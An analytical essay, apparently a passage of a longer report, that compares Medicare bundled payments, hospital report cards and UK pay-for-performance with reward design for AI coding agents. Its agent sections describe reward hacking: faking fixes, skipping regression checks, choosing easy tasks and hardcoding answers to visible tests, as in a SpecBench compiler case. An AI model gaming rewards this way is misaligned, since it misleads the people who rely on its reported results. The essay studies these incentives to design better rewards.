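In April 2016 CMS started Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR), which held hospitals responsible for all related costs from admission until 90 days after discharge, including the surgery and aftercare that a DRG payment leaves out. Surgeons, nursing facilities and others still billed Medicare. At the end of the year, CMS compared each hospital's average claims per episode with a price set in advance. If the price was $25,000, a hospital whose claims averaged $24,200 received a bonus of $800 per episode, and one whose claims averaged $26,000 owed $1,000 per episode. CMS capped both amounts, charged no penalties in the first year, and paid bonuses only to hospitals that met a minimum quality standard.

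CMS randomly assigned 75 metropolitan areas to the scheme and 121 to a control group, then dropped 8 of the 75 because many of their providers were already in another scheme (Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues, 2018, *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement*). *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) removed the 17 control areas that met the same exclusion criteria, which left 67 treated areas and 104 controls. Nearly all hospitals in a treated area had to take part.

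Claims averaged about $25,300 per episode in the control areas and about $800, or 3 percent, less in the treated areas. Most of the difference was in spending on nursing facilities and similar institutions. Hospitals in the control areas sent 31 percent of patients to such institutions, and the scheme cut that share by 3.4 percentage points. It did not shorten hospital stays, probably because the DRG price already gave hospitals a reason to keep them short.

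Medicare saved no money from the lower claims because it paid the difference back to hospitals as bonuses. *Voluntary Regulation*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, attributes this to target prices that were too high.

Einav and colleagues detected no change in complications, emergency visits or readmissions. In one alternative analysis, complications rose by 0.2 percentage points from 1.1 percent, so a small harm remains possible. They also found no change in the number of operations or in how many other illnesses patients had. CMS had assigned whole areas to the scheme, so a hospital could not easily pass an expensive patient to a nearby hospital that Medicare paid differently. Professional ethics and the threat of lawsuits may have helped too.

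### When hospitals could leave

In September 2016, 179 members of Congress complained that compulsory participation was unethical and unauthorized. At the end of 2017, CMS made participation voluntary in the 33 of the 67 treated areas where episodes had historically cost the least. Of the 279 hospitals that then had a choice, 73 stayed in the scheme.

| | Hospitals that stayed | Hospitals that left |
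|---|---|---|
| Average claims per episode before the scheme | $26,146 | $27,776 |
| Estimated change in claims while the scheme was compulsory | −$791 | −$665 |
| Estimated change in claims from nursing facilities and similar institutions | −$518 | −$176 |
| Share that were for-profit | 26.6% | 12.5% |
| Share that were teaching hospitals | 4.3% | 16.1% |

The hospitals that stayed had been about $1,600 cheaper per episode before the scheme began. A hospital whose claims are already below the price has a reason to stay, because it earns a bonus without changing anything. Einav and colleagues call this selection on levels. Hospitals may also stay because they are good at cutting costs, which the researchers call selection on slopes. The main argument for voluntary schemes is that selection on slopes would attract the hospitals that can cut costs the most. There was some sign of it in claims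 from nursing facilities, but the difference in total claims could easily be due to chance.

Selection on levels was stronger because hospitals differ far more in what they cost than in how they respond. In the areas where participation became voluntary, Einav and colleagues estimate that average claims under the old system varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of about $4,500. The scheme reduced claims there by an average of only about $250. They used these estimates to predict what Medicare would spend per episode under three arrangements:

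- separate payments for everyone: $25,517
- the voluntary scheme: $25,055
- the compulsory scheme: $23,659

The compulsory scheme is cheapest mainly because its prices were, on average, almost $1,900 below what hospitals would otherwise have claimed. This difference is a transfer from hospitals to Medicare. The gain from more efficient care, net of the effort it takes, is only $123 per episode. The case for compulsion also depends on why hospitals left. Compulsion does better overall if they left out of inertia, but the voluntary scheme does much better than this comparison suggests if staying would have imposed real costs on them, such as hiring staff to coordinate care.

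### Which patients hospitals took

A 2021 study by Wilcock and others found that the scheme's savings relative to control hospitals fell from $976 per episode in the second year to $331 in the fourth, according to the Commonwealth Fund's summary, *How Hospitals Respond to Incentives in Bundled Payment Models for Joint Surgery*. The $331 could be due to chance. Where participation was voluntary, 93.3 percent of the hospitals with the most expensive patients dropped out, compared with 51.8 percent of those with the least expensive. CMS had planned to base prices more and more on regional averages instead of each hospital's own history, which made the scheme worse for hospitals with expensive patients.

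Where participation remained compulsory, Wilcock and others found that hospitals treated healthier patients, and that this and the choice of where to operate explained most of the lost savings. Einav and colleagues had found no change in patients, but their trial results cover 2016 and 2017. In January 2018 Medicare began to pay for outpatient knee replacements, which CJR did not cover at first. Suppose the price of an episode was $25,000 and a healthy patient would cost $19,000. The hospital could add $6,000 to its margin under the scheme by admitting that patient, but nothing by operating on an outpatient basis. Control hospitals had no such reason to admit healthy patients, so a CJR hospital's patients within the scheme could be healthier than theirs even if it had turned no sick patients away.

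The findings for 2018 still conflict. Einav and colleagues looked for steering in the first year of voluntary participation, when surgeons could have sent simple cases to hospitals that had stayed in the scheme and complex ones to hospitals that had left. They found no clear evidence that surgeons did this, and no effect of the scheme on where knee operations took place. Their data end in September 2018, while Wilcock and others followed hospitals for longer.

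A larger form of selection would be to operate on fewer people. *Hospital–Physician Integration and the Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Program* (Post, Harris and colleagues, 2026) followed patients newly diagnosed with arthritis of the hip or knee. Those in CJR areas were 1.9 percentage points less likely to have a joint replaced within a year, a reduction of about 15 percent. Knee patients in CJR areas who had surgery were 4.6 percentage points less likely to have it as outpatients. This agrees with Wilcock and others, although fewer CJR hospitals were equipped for outpatient surgery in 2018.

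The 15 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the trial. Einav and colleagues estimated that eligible operations rose by 0.1 per 1,000 Medicare patients (standard error 0.5), from a base of 23.6. A 15 percent fall would have been about 3.5 per 1,000. Post and colleagues compared only the areas where participation was always compulsory with all 104 control areas. CMS had kept the scheme compulsory in the areas with higher past spending, so this comparison is not randomized, and there are no earlier data to show whether the two groups' surgery rates already differed.

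*Association of Physician Group Practice Participation in Bundled Payments With Patient Selection* (Joynt Maddox, Orav and colleagues, 2021) compared 91 groups of orthopedic surgeons in an older voluntary scheme with 169 similar groups outside it. The patients' average burden of illness did not change. The share who were disabled fell by 0.8 percentage points more in the participating groups, so any selection was small.

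The evidence that hospitals choose whether to join is much stronger than the evidence that they choose patients. A hospital decides once whether to join and can use its own accounts to do so, but it has to select patients one at a time and needs its surgeons to cooperate.

### Surgeons with report cards

Surgeons did avoid sicker patients when states published their results. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These report cards reward a measured result through the provider's reputation, so they are closer to outcome-based supervision than an episode price is.

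Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared trends in these two states with trends elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They measured how sick patients were by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the year before treatment. By these measures, the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by 4 to 5 percent relative to other states after the report cards appeared. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can hardly turn away, showed no such decline, so the change came from who received surgery and not from a healthier population.

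Among heart attack patients, the chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from 13.1 percent, and healthier patients accounted for all of the increase. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4 percent. Their death rate also rose by 0.8 percentage points in one of the two main analyses.

One benefit of the report cards was that sicker patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. The evidence comes from report cards in only two states, but the harm to sicker patients also appears when those states are compared only with their neighbors.

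Earlier studies had praised New York's report card because deaths after bypass surgery fell, but those studies counted only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery can fall while more people die in total. A developer who judges an agent only on the tasks it attempts could make the same mistake.

### What risk adjustment misses

Both states had adjusted the death rates for how sick each surgeon's patients were. Risk adjustment of this kind usually works in three steps:

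1. The analyst collects past cases, with their results and whatever facts about each patient are on record.
2. A statistical model uses those facts to predict the result for each new patient.
3. The analyst compares the surgeon's actual results with the sum of the predictions.

If the model predicted that 5 of a surgeon's 100 patients would die and 4 did, the surgeon did better than expected. To set a payment, the model predicts cost instead of deaths, and the predicted cost becomes the price. CJR began with a simple version that gave each hospital four prices, based on whether the patient had a major complication and whether the hip was broken.

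Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why surgeons may still avoid sick patients. Surgeons know things about a patient that the database does not contain, such as how severe the diabetes is. Weak surgeons also have a reason to treat healthy patients, because nearly every surgeon gets good results with them and their weakness will not show. Finally, results for sick patients vary more, and a surgeon may fear a run of bad luck more than they welcome a run of good luck.

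In the bug example, the agent can exploit what the database leaves out. The 20 major bugs earn 25 points each under scheme C. Suppose all 20 are correctly labeled "major", but 10 take 15 steps to fix and the other 10 take 35. An agent that can tell from the code which are easier will fix those 10, for a net gain of 100 points, and leave the others, which would lose it 100.

Dividing cases into finer classes reduces this problem, and Medicare increased the number of DRGs from 467 in 1983 to 761 in 2020. But *Hospital Reimbursement in the Presence of Cherry Picking and Upcoding* (Savva, Debo and Shumsky, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that selection can persist even if all patients in a class cost the same. Some hospitals in the model invest in efficiency and treat everyone, while others invest less and treat only simple cases. Upcoding, or putting cheap patients in an expensive class,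 lowers the class's average cost and any price based on it, so hospitals have more reason to avoid the patients who really belong there.

Better data help only up to a point. Even using every patient characteristic available to them, Einav and colleagues left at least half of the variation between hospitals' costs unexplained. This unexplained variation can also hurt honest providers. Kim, Meath and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes*, studied hospitals with many patients poor enough to qualify for Medicaid as well as Medicare. Under CJR, these hospitals reduced spending about as much as others, but they needed larger cuts to earn a bonus and were less likely to get one.

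### Making everyone take part

Medicare has returned to compulsory schemes, starting in January 2026 with TEAM, the Transforming Episode Accountability Model. Trilliant Health's *Episode Cost and Quality Are Not Correlated for LEJR* reports that 721 hospitals must take part. They are responsible for the costs of joint replacements and four other kinds of surgery until 30 days after discharge.

TEAM's first year has not yet ended, so nobody can compare a full year of spending with the targets. Results from voluntary schemes are an uncertain guide to its effects. *Physician and Hospital Performance in Medicare’s Updated Bundled-Payment Model for Joint Replacement* (Crowley, Kilaru and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals in TEAM's voluntary predecessor cut spending by $613 per joint replacement relative to similar hospitals outside it. But the study excluded hospitals that withdrew in March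 2019, and hospitals that have to take part may respond less than those that chose to.

A compulsory version of the joint-replacement scheme, called CJR-X, will cover the whole country from January 1, 2028, according to CMS (2026), three months later than the date in HFMA's summary. *CMS Finalizes Nationwide Expansion of Joint Replacement Bundled Payment Model*, a notice from AHCA/NCAL, an association of nursing homes, reports that CMS said the original scheme saved Medicare more than $100 million. Einav and colleagues found no net saving in the first two years, so any such saving must either have come later or depend on a different calculation.

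Hospitals that are required to join can still choose their patients or move them out of the scheme. TEAM and CJR-X both include hospital outpatients, which closes the gap that opened in 2018, but Trilliant Health's *By January 1, 2028, Nearly Every Hospital Will Be Subject to Episode-Based* notes that neither covers operations at independent surgery centers. If simple cases move there, the hospitals' remaining patients will be more expensive on average, even if no one intended it.

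To discourage hospitals from selecting patients, Savva and colleagues propose that the payer work out how many patients of each class a hospital should expect to treat, then pay a bonus for each patient above that number and charge a penalty for each patient below it. In their model, any such penalty reduces the number of patients hospitals turn away.

A developer can do this more easily than Medicare because it knows exactly which tasks it assigned. Suppose scheme B also deducts 17 points for each bug left unfixed. Fixing all 100 bugs still nets 0, but fixing only the minor ones now nets 320 − 20 × 17 = −20. The agent also scores better for fixing a major bug (−16) than for giving up after two steps (−19), so training would reinforce the fix. But the deduction also strengthens the incentive to fake a fix. An agent that can fake one in a single step nets 8 points, which is now 25 more than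 it gets for leaving the bug alone. Without the deduction, the difference was 8.

### Tasks that training passes over

An agent in training cannot choose its tasks, but training favors some of them. Under the simple method described earlier, the agent learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail, because each attempt's reward equals the average.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at each bug. If it fixes one bug half the time, there is an 87.5 percent chance that the four attempts include both successes and failures. If it fixes another bug once in 100 attempts, the chance is about 4 percent. The agent therefore gets about 22 times as many useful comparisons from the first bug as from the second. With 64 attempts at the harder bug, the chance would rise to 47 percent, but the developer would have to pay for 16 times as many attempts.

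A rising average score can hide this. If success on minor bugs goes from 60 to 95 percent and success on major ones from 1 to 2 percent, success on the whole list goes from 48 to 76 percent. The arithmetic suggests that training will mostly improve performance on tasks the agent can already sometimes do. The extent of this in practice depends on how much skill on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, so a developer should report success separately for each difficulty level.

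An agent can also learn to give up. The example of the agent that quit major bugs after two steps was calculated from the training method and a penalty for each step, not observed in an experiment. Some evidence suggests that models will use a way out if they have one, since GPT-5 cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues let it flag impossible tasks for a human. Flagging was the right choice for those tasks, but we can only guess whether an agent would also flag difficult tasks that it could complete.

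An agent rewarded for outcomes has more reason to give up than a hospital paid by DRG, because Medicare pays for a treated patient even if the treatment fails. Under scheme C, the agent breaks even on a 25-step bug only if it is certain to fix it. With an 80 percent chance of success, it earns an average of 20 points for 25 steps of work. The attempt would be worthwhile only if the reward exceeded 31.25 points, so an adjustment for difficulty has to account for the chance of failure as well as the number of steps.

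Unlike an agent in training, a company that sells an agent's work may well share the surgeons' fear of bad luck, because it could lose several customers after one public failure.

### Tasks that developers choose to report

A company can select tasks at the same two levels as a hospital. If a customer lets suppliers choose how they are paid, those that already work cheaply have the most to gain from a fixed price. Suppose a customer pays two companies $1 for each step their agents take, and each company fixes half the bugs. One agent takes 7 steps per bug and the other takes 11, so the customer pays an average of $9 per bug. The customer then offers a fixed price of $9 per bug to any company that wants it. The first company accepts, and the second keeps charging by the step. The customer now pays an average of $10 per bug for the same work.

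This follows from the same logic as selection on levels at hospitals, but nobody has run such a trial with suppliers of AI agents. A customer also has less power than Medicare, because a supplier that dislikes the fixed price can sell to someone else.

Developers can also choose which test results to publish. Suppose one agent fixes 98 percent of minor bugs and 70 percent of major ones, while a weaker agent fixes 96 percent and 30 percent. On the 80 minor bugs they differ by fewer than two fixes, which could be luck, but on the 20 major ones the better agent fixes 14 and the weaker one 6. The weaker agent's developer has a reason to publish only the results for minor bugs, much as a weak surgeon has a reason to choose healthier patients. Again, we can only guess how often developers do this.

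A customer can protect itself by choosing the test tasks and by counting every assigned task in the result. An agent that declines 20 of 100 bugs and fixes 78 of the other 80 has a success rate of 97.5 percent on the bugs it attempted and 78 percent on the bugs it was assigned.

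## Rewarding whole tasks: skimped work

An agent that takes on every bug and labels each one honestly can still score higher by doing less work on each. Suppose an honest fix includes one regression check, a step that tests whether the fix has broken something that used to work. The tests that determine the reward do not cover the parts of the program that might have broken. If the agent skips the check on all 100 bugs, it takes 800 steps instead of 900 but still receives 900 points under scheme B or C. It comes out 100 points ahead, while an honest agent only breaks even. Under scheme A, which rewards each approved step, skipping the checks would leave the agent 20 points worse off.

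This is skimping only if the check was useful. Hospitals have the same incentive to save when Medicare pays them a fixed price per stay, and researchers have tried to find out whether the care hospitals dropped after 1983 had been helping patients.

### Shorter stays after 1983

Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, examined the records of 16,758 Medicare patients in 300 hospitals across five states. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarizes the project. Half the patients were hospitalized in 1981 or 1982, before Medicare introduced DRG prices, and half in 1985 or 1986. Each had one of five often fatal conditions: heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a broken hip or a stroke. The researchers adjusted outcomes for how sick patients were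 on admission, and physicians judged the quality of the care itself.

In *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation*, Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990) analyzed 14,012 patients and found that stays became 24 percent shorter. The first two rows of the table come from their paper. The last row follows from the rise of 3 percentage points, or 22 percent, that Draper and colleagues reported.

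| | 1981–82 | 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Died in the hospital | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Died within 180 days, adjusted for sickness on admission | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Left the hospital in an unstable condition | about 14% | about 17% |

Deaths in the hospital fell by 3.5 percentage points, but deaths within 180 days fell by only 0.6 points. A hospital that discharges patients sooner will have fewer deaths on its premises even if nobody lives longer. A payer that counted only deaths in the hospital would have greatly overestimated the reform's benefit.

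Most of the other results were reassuring. The quality of care improved for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure and did not change significantly for the other two conditions, and readmission rates stayed the same. But the number of patients who went home in an unstable condition grew by 43 percent. Of the patients who left unstable, 16 percent died within 90 days, compared with 10 percent of those who left stable.

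A rough calculation shows how this could happen while overall mortality fell. If instability caused the whole 6-point difference in deaths, 30 more unstable patients in every 1,000 would mean about 2 more deaths. The true number is probably lower, because patients who leave unstable tend to be sicker in other ways too. With roughly 7,000 patients in each period, chance could move the 180-day death rate by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so the study could not have detected a harm of 2 deaths per 1,000 in its overall mortality figures.

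### What a study without a control group can show

Draper and colleagues explain that a controlled experiment was impossible because the whole country came under the new system at the same time. A comparison of two periods measures a sum:

observed change = effect of the new payment + change that would have happened anyway

Deaths within 180 days fell by 0.6 percentage points, but that drop alone can't establish whether the new payment prevented deaths or caused them. If nothing else changed, the payment prevented 0.6 deaths per 100 patients. But if better treatment alone would have cut the death rate by 2 points, the payment caused 1.4 additional deaths per 100 patients.

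Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation*, tried to separate the two parts by studying trends over time and comparing subgroups of patients and hospitals. They concluded that the reform had not affected mortality and that hospital care had been improving before the reform and continued to improve afterwards. They also concluded that the reform had made patients more likely to go home unstable. This last conclusion is more convincing than the one about mortality, because shorter stays lead directly to unstable discharges, and a general improvement in care would, if anything, have made them rarer.

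Cutler (1995), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment*, compared hospitals under the reform. All of them lost the extra payment for extra care, but their average price per patient changed by different amounts. Where the average price fell, a larger share of deaths occurred in the hospital or shortly after discharge. A year after discharge, the difference had disappeared. The lower prices therefore seem to have brought forward deaths that would have occurred within the year anyway. This harm would have appeared in a study that followed patients for a month but not in one that looked only at the one-year death rate, even though some patients had probably lost months of life.

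This result concerns the level of the price, which has no counterpart in training. It is more relevant to a customer who pushes down the price a company charges for its agent's work. Cutler also studied what happened when hospitals stopped being paid for each additional unit of care, a change that does resemble a fixed reward per task. Readmissions rose as a result, but Cutler attributes the rise to changes in hospitals' accounting, not to sicker patients. The RAND researchers found no rise in readmissions for their five conditions. If accounting can change the readmission rate, the rate is a poor measure of skimping unless someone also checks the patients' health.

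### Costs that move outside the episode

Some recovery moved out of the hospital. Kahn and colleagues found that among patients who had been living at home, 4 percent more were discharged somewhere other than home, and an additional 1 percent had long stays in nursing homes. The DRG price doesn't cover nursing home care or the time a relative spends looking after the patient, so a hospital can save more than society as a whole does.

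Suppose a hospital saves $3,000 by discharging a patient two days early, and the patient then spends six days in a nursing facility at $450 a day. The total cost of care falls by only $300, and Medicare spends $2,700 more because it pays the nursing facility on top of the hospital's full DRG price.

Other patients go to long-term care hospitals, which treat people who need hospital care for weeks. The number of these hospitals more than doubled between 1993 and 2011, and Medicare's annual spending on them rose from $398 million to $5.6 billion, according to Medical Xpress (2015). Since 2002 Medicare has paid them a lump sum per stay. It pays less if the patient leaves before a threshold day, so that a hospital can't collect the full amount for a very short stay.

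The size of the reduction gave these hospitals a strong reason to time discharges around the threshold. For a patient with a respiratory illness who needed a ventilator for a long time, the standard payment was $79,128 if the patient left on day 29 or later, but could be as low as $31,376 on day 28, so one more night was worth up to $47,752. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, put the typical jump at about $13,500 and found that discharges increased substantially after the threshold. *Strategic Patient Discharge* describes the same pattern and finds it more often at for-profit hospitals and at those that leading chains had acquired.

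A rule against overly short stays thus gave hospitals a reason to keep patients who were ready to leave. Once a stay passed the threshold, each further day cost the hospital money and usually earned nothing, so the incentive to discharge early returned. A developer who tries to prevent skimping by requiring a minimum number of steps could cause both problems. The agent would pad easy tasks up to the minimum and still have no reason to go beyond it on hard ones.

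### Telling waste from useful work

Long-term care hospitals are a rare case in which researchers could show that much of the care was wasteful. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2023), in *Long-Term Care Hospitals*, studied what happened when one of these hospitals opened in a new market. Most of its patients would otherwise have gone to skilled nursing facilities, which provide medically similar care for much less money. The patients were no better off, or worse off, on every outcome the researchers could measure. The researchers estimate that Medicare could save about $4.6 billion a year by not allowing transfers to long-term care hospitals.

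The 1983 reform seems to have cut both useful and wasteful work. Stays fell by a quarter without a visible rise in deaths, so many of the lost days had probably done little for survival. But the increase in unstable discharges suggests that some of the other lost days had been useful. In the joint-replacement trial, hospitals used less institutional aftercare with no detectable rise in complications, which looks more like a cut in waste.

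The table lists signs that can help tell the two apart, for hospitals and, by inference, for AI agents.

| Where to look | The lost work was wasteful | The lost work was useful |
|---|---|---|
| Results that do not affect the reward | No change, in a sample large enough to detect one | Worse |
| Results some months later | No change | Worse, even if early results looked fine |
| Costs outside the episode | No change | Higher: more nursing care, or more new bugs |
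| Cases that lost the most work | Do as well as comparable cases | Do worse |
| A random sample in which someone restores the work | Costs more and gains nothing | Improves |

Skipping the regression check may or may not be skimping. Suppose the check would have caught a fault in 8 of the 100 fixes, and each fault takes 25 steps to repair later. The checks take 100 steps and save 200, so an agent that leaves them out is skimping. If they would have caught only 2 faults, they save 50 steps and are not worth running, provided that the faults do no other damage in the meantime. The checks break even at 4 faults per 100 fixes. The agent nets 100 points by skipping them in both cases, so the developer can't tell from its behavior which case applies.

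The developer could find out by running the check on a random sample of finished fixes, but the sample would have to be large. Among 20 fixes, the check would find an average of 1.6 faults at the higher rate and 0.4 at the lower one, and about one sample in five would contain no faults even at the higher rate. Among 300 fixes, the averages would be 24 and 6, which are much easier to tell apart.

The faults also cause problems after the episode ends, because each becomes a new bug on a later list. In training, these later bugs don't affect an agent's reward if it depends only on the current list. A company that charges per fixed bug, however, would collect a second fee for repairing what it broke. Hospitals can likewise collect a second DRG payment when a patient returns, which is one reason Medicare penalizes excess readmissions.

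### Code that passes its tests

Many AI agents write code that passes its tests but that experienced programmers would not accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. An agent writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it solves the problem. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

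Maintainers do not always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent, so METR scaled the agents' results so that a model with 34 percent of its patches approved would score 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

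The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code, or did not solve the original problem. A regression check might have caught the patches that broke other code. By the maintainers' standards, GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than that of Anthropic's models.

This work expanded on a smaller study of 18 tasks and one model, in which METR's own staff reviewed the code. The earlier tasks were much harder, since the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study.

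METR's comparison shows a gap but not its cause, because METR applied two standards to the same patches without varying how the models were trained. Training on test results may have led them to neglect whatever tests do not cover, as the multitask model predicts. But each agent also had only one attempt and no feedback from the maintainers, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a rejected patch. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the problems, which suggests that the agents sometimes lacked information about the project's requirements.

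Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so a correct solution that works differently can fail them. METR did a small check of patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 problems. Still, a developer whose agent fails hidden tests should read some of the failures before concluding that the agent skimped.

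### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the measure. Agents had to build 30 programs, from a simple file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required.

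gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

On one database task, an agent's program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. The code for combining tables and the code for grouping results each worked alone, but the grouping code could not use columns that the combining code produced. Agents built on leading models and on weaker ones all scored close to the maximum on visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished them. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. In runs near the worst end of the range, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length.

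Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. That label is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together will leave the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with a lack of skill. Zhao and colleagues also report that deliberate exploits were rare.

One of those exploits shows how selecting for a score can make the work worse. The task was to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The search software had the agent write several candidates and kept whichever passed the most visible tests.

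| Candidate | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A 2,900-line table of the answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% |

The software kept the table of answers. In this case the measure clearly caused the loss, because the software would have kept the genuine compiler if it had selected by the hidden tests.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features and left the hidden tests unchanged. The gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points. The agent could evidently make the features work together but had lacked a reason, or at least a signal, to do so. On the compiler task, however, the gap widened by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combinations there were hard to get right. A developer who adds a missing quality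 to the reward can therefore expect an improvement only if the agent can already produce that quality.

These experiments involved no training, so the results apply to selecting and instructing an agent rather than to training one. The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is better evidence about training, because the agent trained in the ordinary way did worse on hidden tests than the MONA agent.

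### Work that people grade

Most office work has no tests to pass, so someone has to judge it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded models on tasks drawn from its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

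One of the failures resembles a skipped check. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failed runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. Reading a few of the empty answers might have exposed the mistake. The score cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra would have understood the problem if it had looked.

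Newer models did not close the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in a November round met the employee standard. The models often relied on their first attempts at research tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This difference shows that the benchmarks don't measure everything an employer wants. Epoch did not compare models trained under different rewards, so the results do not show that training for high scores caused the shortfall.

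Shortfalls of this kind can shrink quickly. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best early agent matched or beat a professional's work on 2.5 percent of a collection of freelance projects, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8 percent. Part of this increase came from better software around the models. The increase suggests that agents had been failing largely because they could not do the work, rather than because they were saving effort.

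### Twice the output, no more reversals

A target that counts finished work but ignores its quality does not always make the work visibly worse. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

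The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. According to He and colleagues, in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there.

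The target may have put little pressure on quality. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose mainly as each developer began to use AI and then used it more, and AI let them produce more without necessarily taking less care. The people who worked towards the target also had colleagues and reputations to consider. The case is therefore better evidence about the effects of using AI than about the effects of rewarding a count.

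Work outside the target did shrink. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If the lost human reviews had rarely caught anything the software missed, the company cut waste.

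The steady rate of reversals points in that direction, but somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change, and fewer people were now reading the code. Reversals also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain next year. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Some of those fixes may have repaired old faults that developers finally had time for, and others may have repaired new faults in AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no records from the company's bug tracker.

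## Adding quality measures and audits

Paying for a whole case encourages skimping and misreporting. Payers have tried to counter this with bonuses or penalties based on quality measures, and with audits of some of the finished work. An AI developer can likewise score an agent's work against a list of criteria or review a sample of it.

### Paying family doctors for steps and for results

In 2004 Britain's National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which tied 20 to 25 percent of a family practice's income to about 150 measures. Practices earned money for taking certain steps, such as measuring a heart patient's blood pressure, and for achieving intermediate results, such as getting that blood pressure below a target.

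*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded quality with the trend before each payment began or ended. The table gives the median difference from that trend, in percentage points.

| What the measure rewarded | One year after payment began | Three years after it began | Three years after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
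| Simple steps, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex steps, such as screening diabetic patients' eyes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Intermediate results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| All measures | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |

Payment affected the steps doctors took more than it affected patients' results, as one would expect if doctors have more control over what they do than over how patients respond. The small gains after three years are harder to interpret because estimating them requires assuming that care would have kept improving at its earlier pace without the money, and because some measures were already close to 100 percent.

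The losses after payment ended look larger than the gains, though the two columns mostly cover different measures. Where Ho and colleagues had data on both for the same or similar measures, the median gain after three years was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9. Some of the loss is probably due to missing records. A doctor who measures blood pressure without recording it is counted as having skipped the measurement and missed the target. Developers have less of this problem because software can log an agent's steps automatically.

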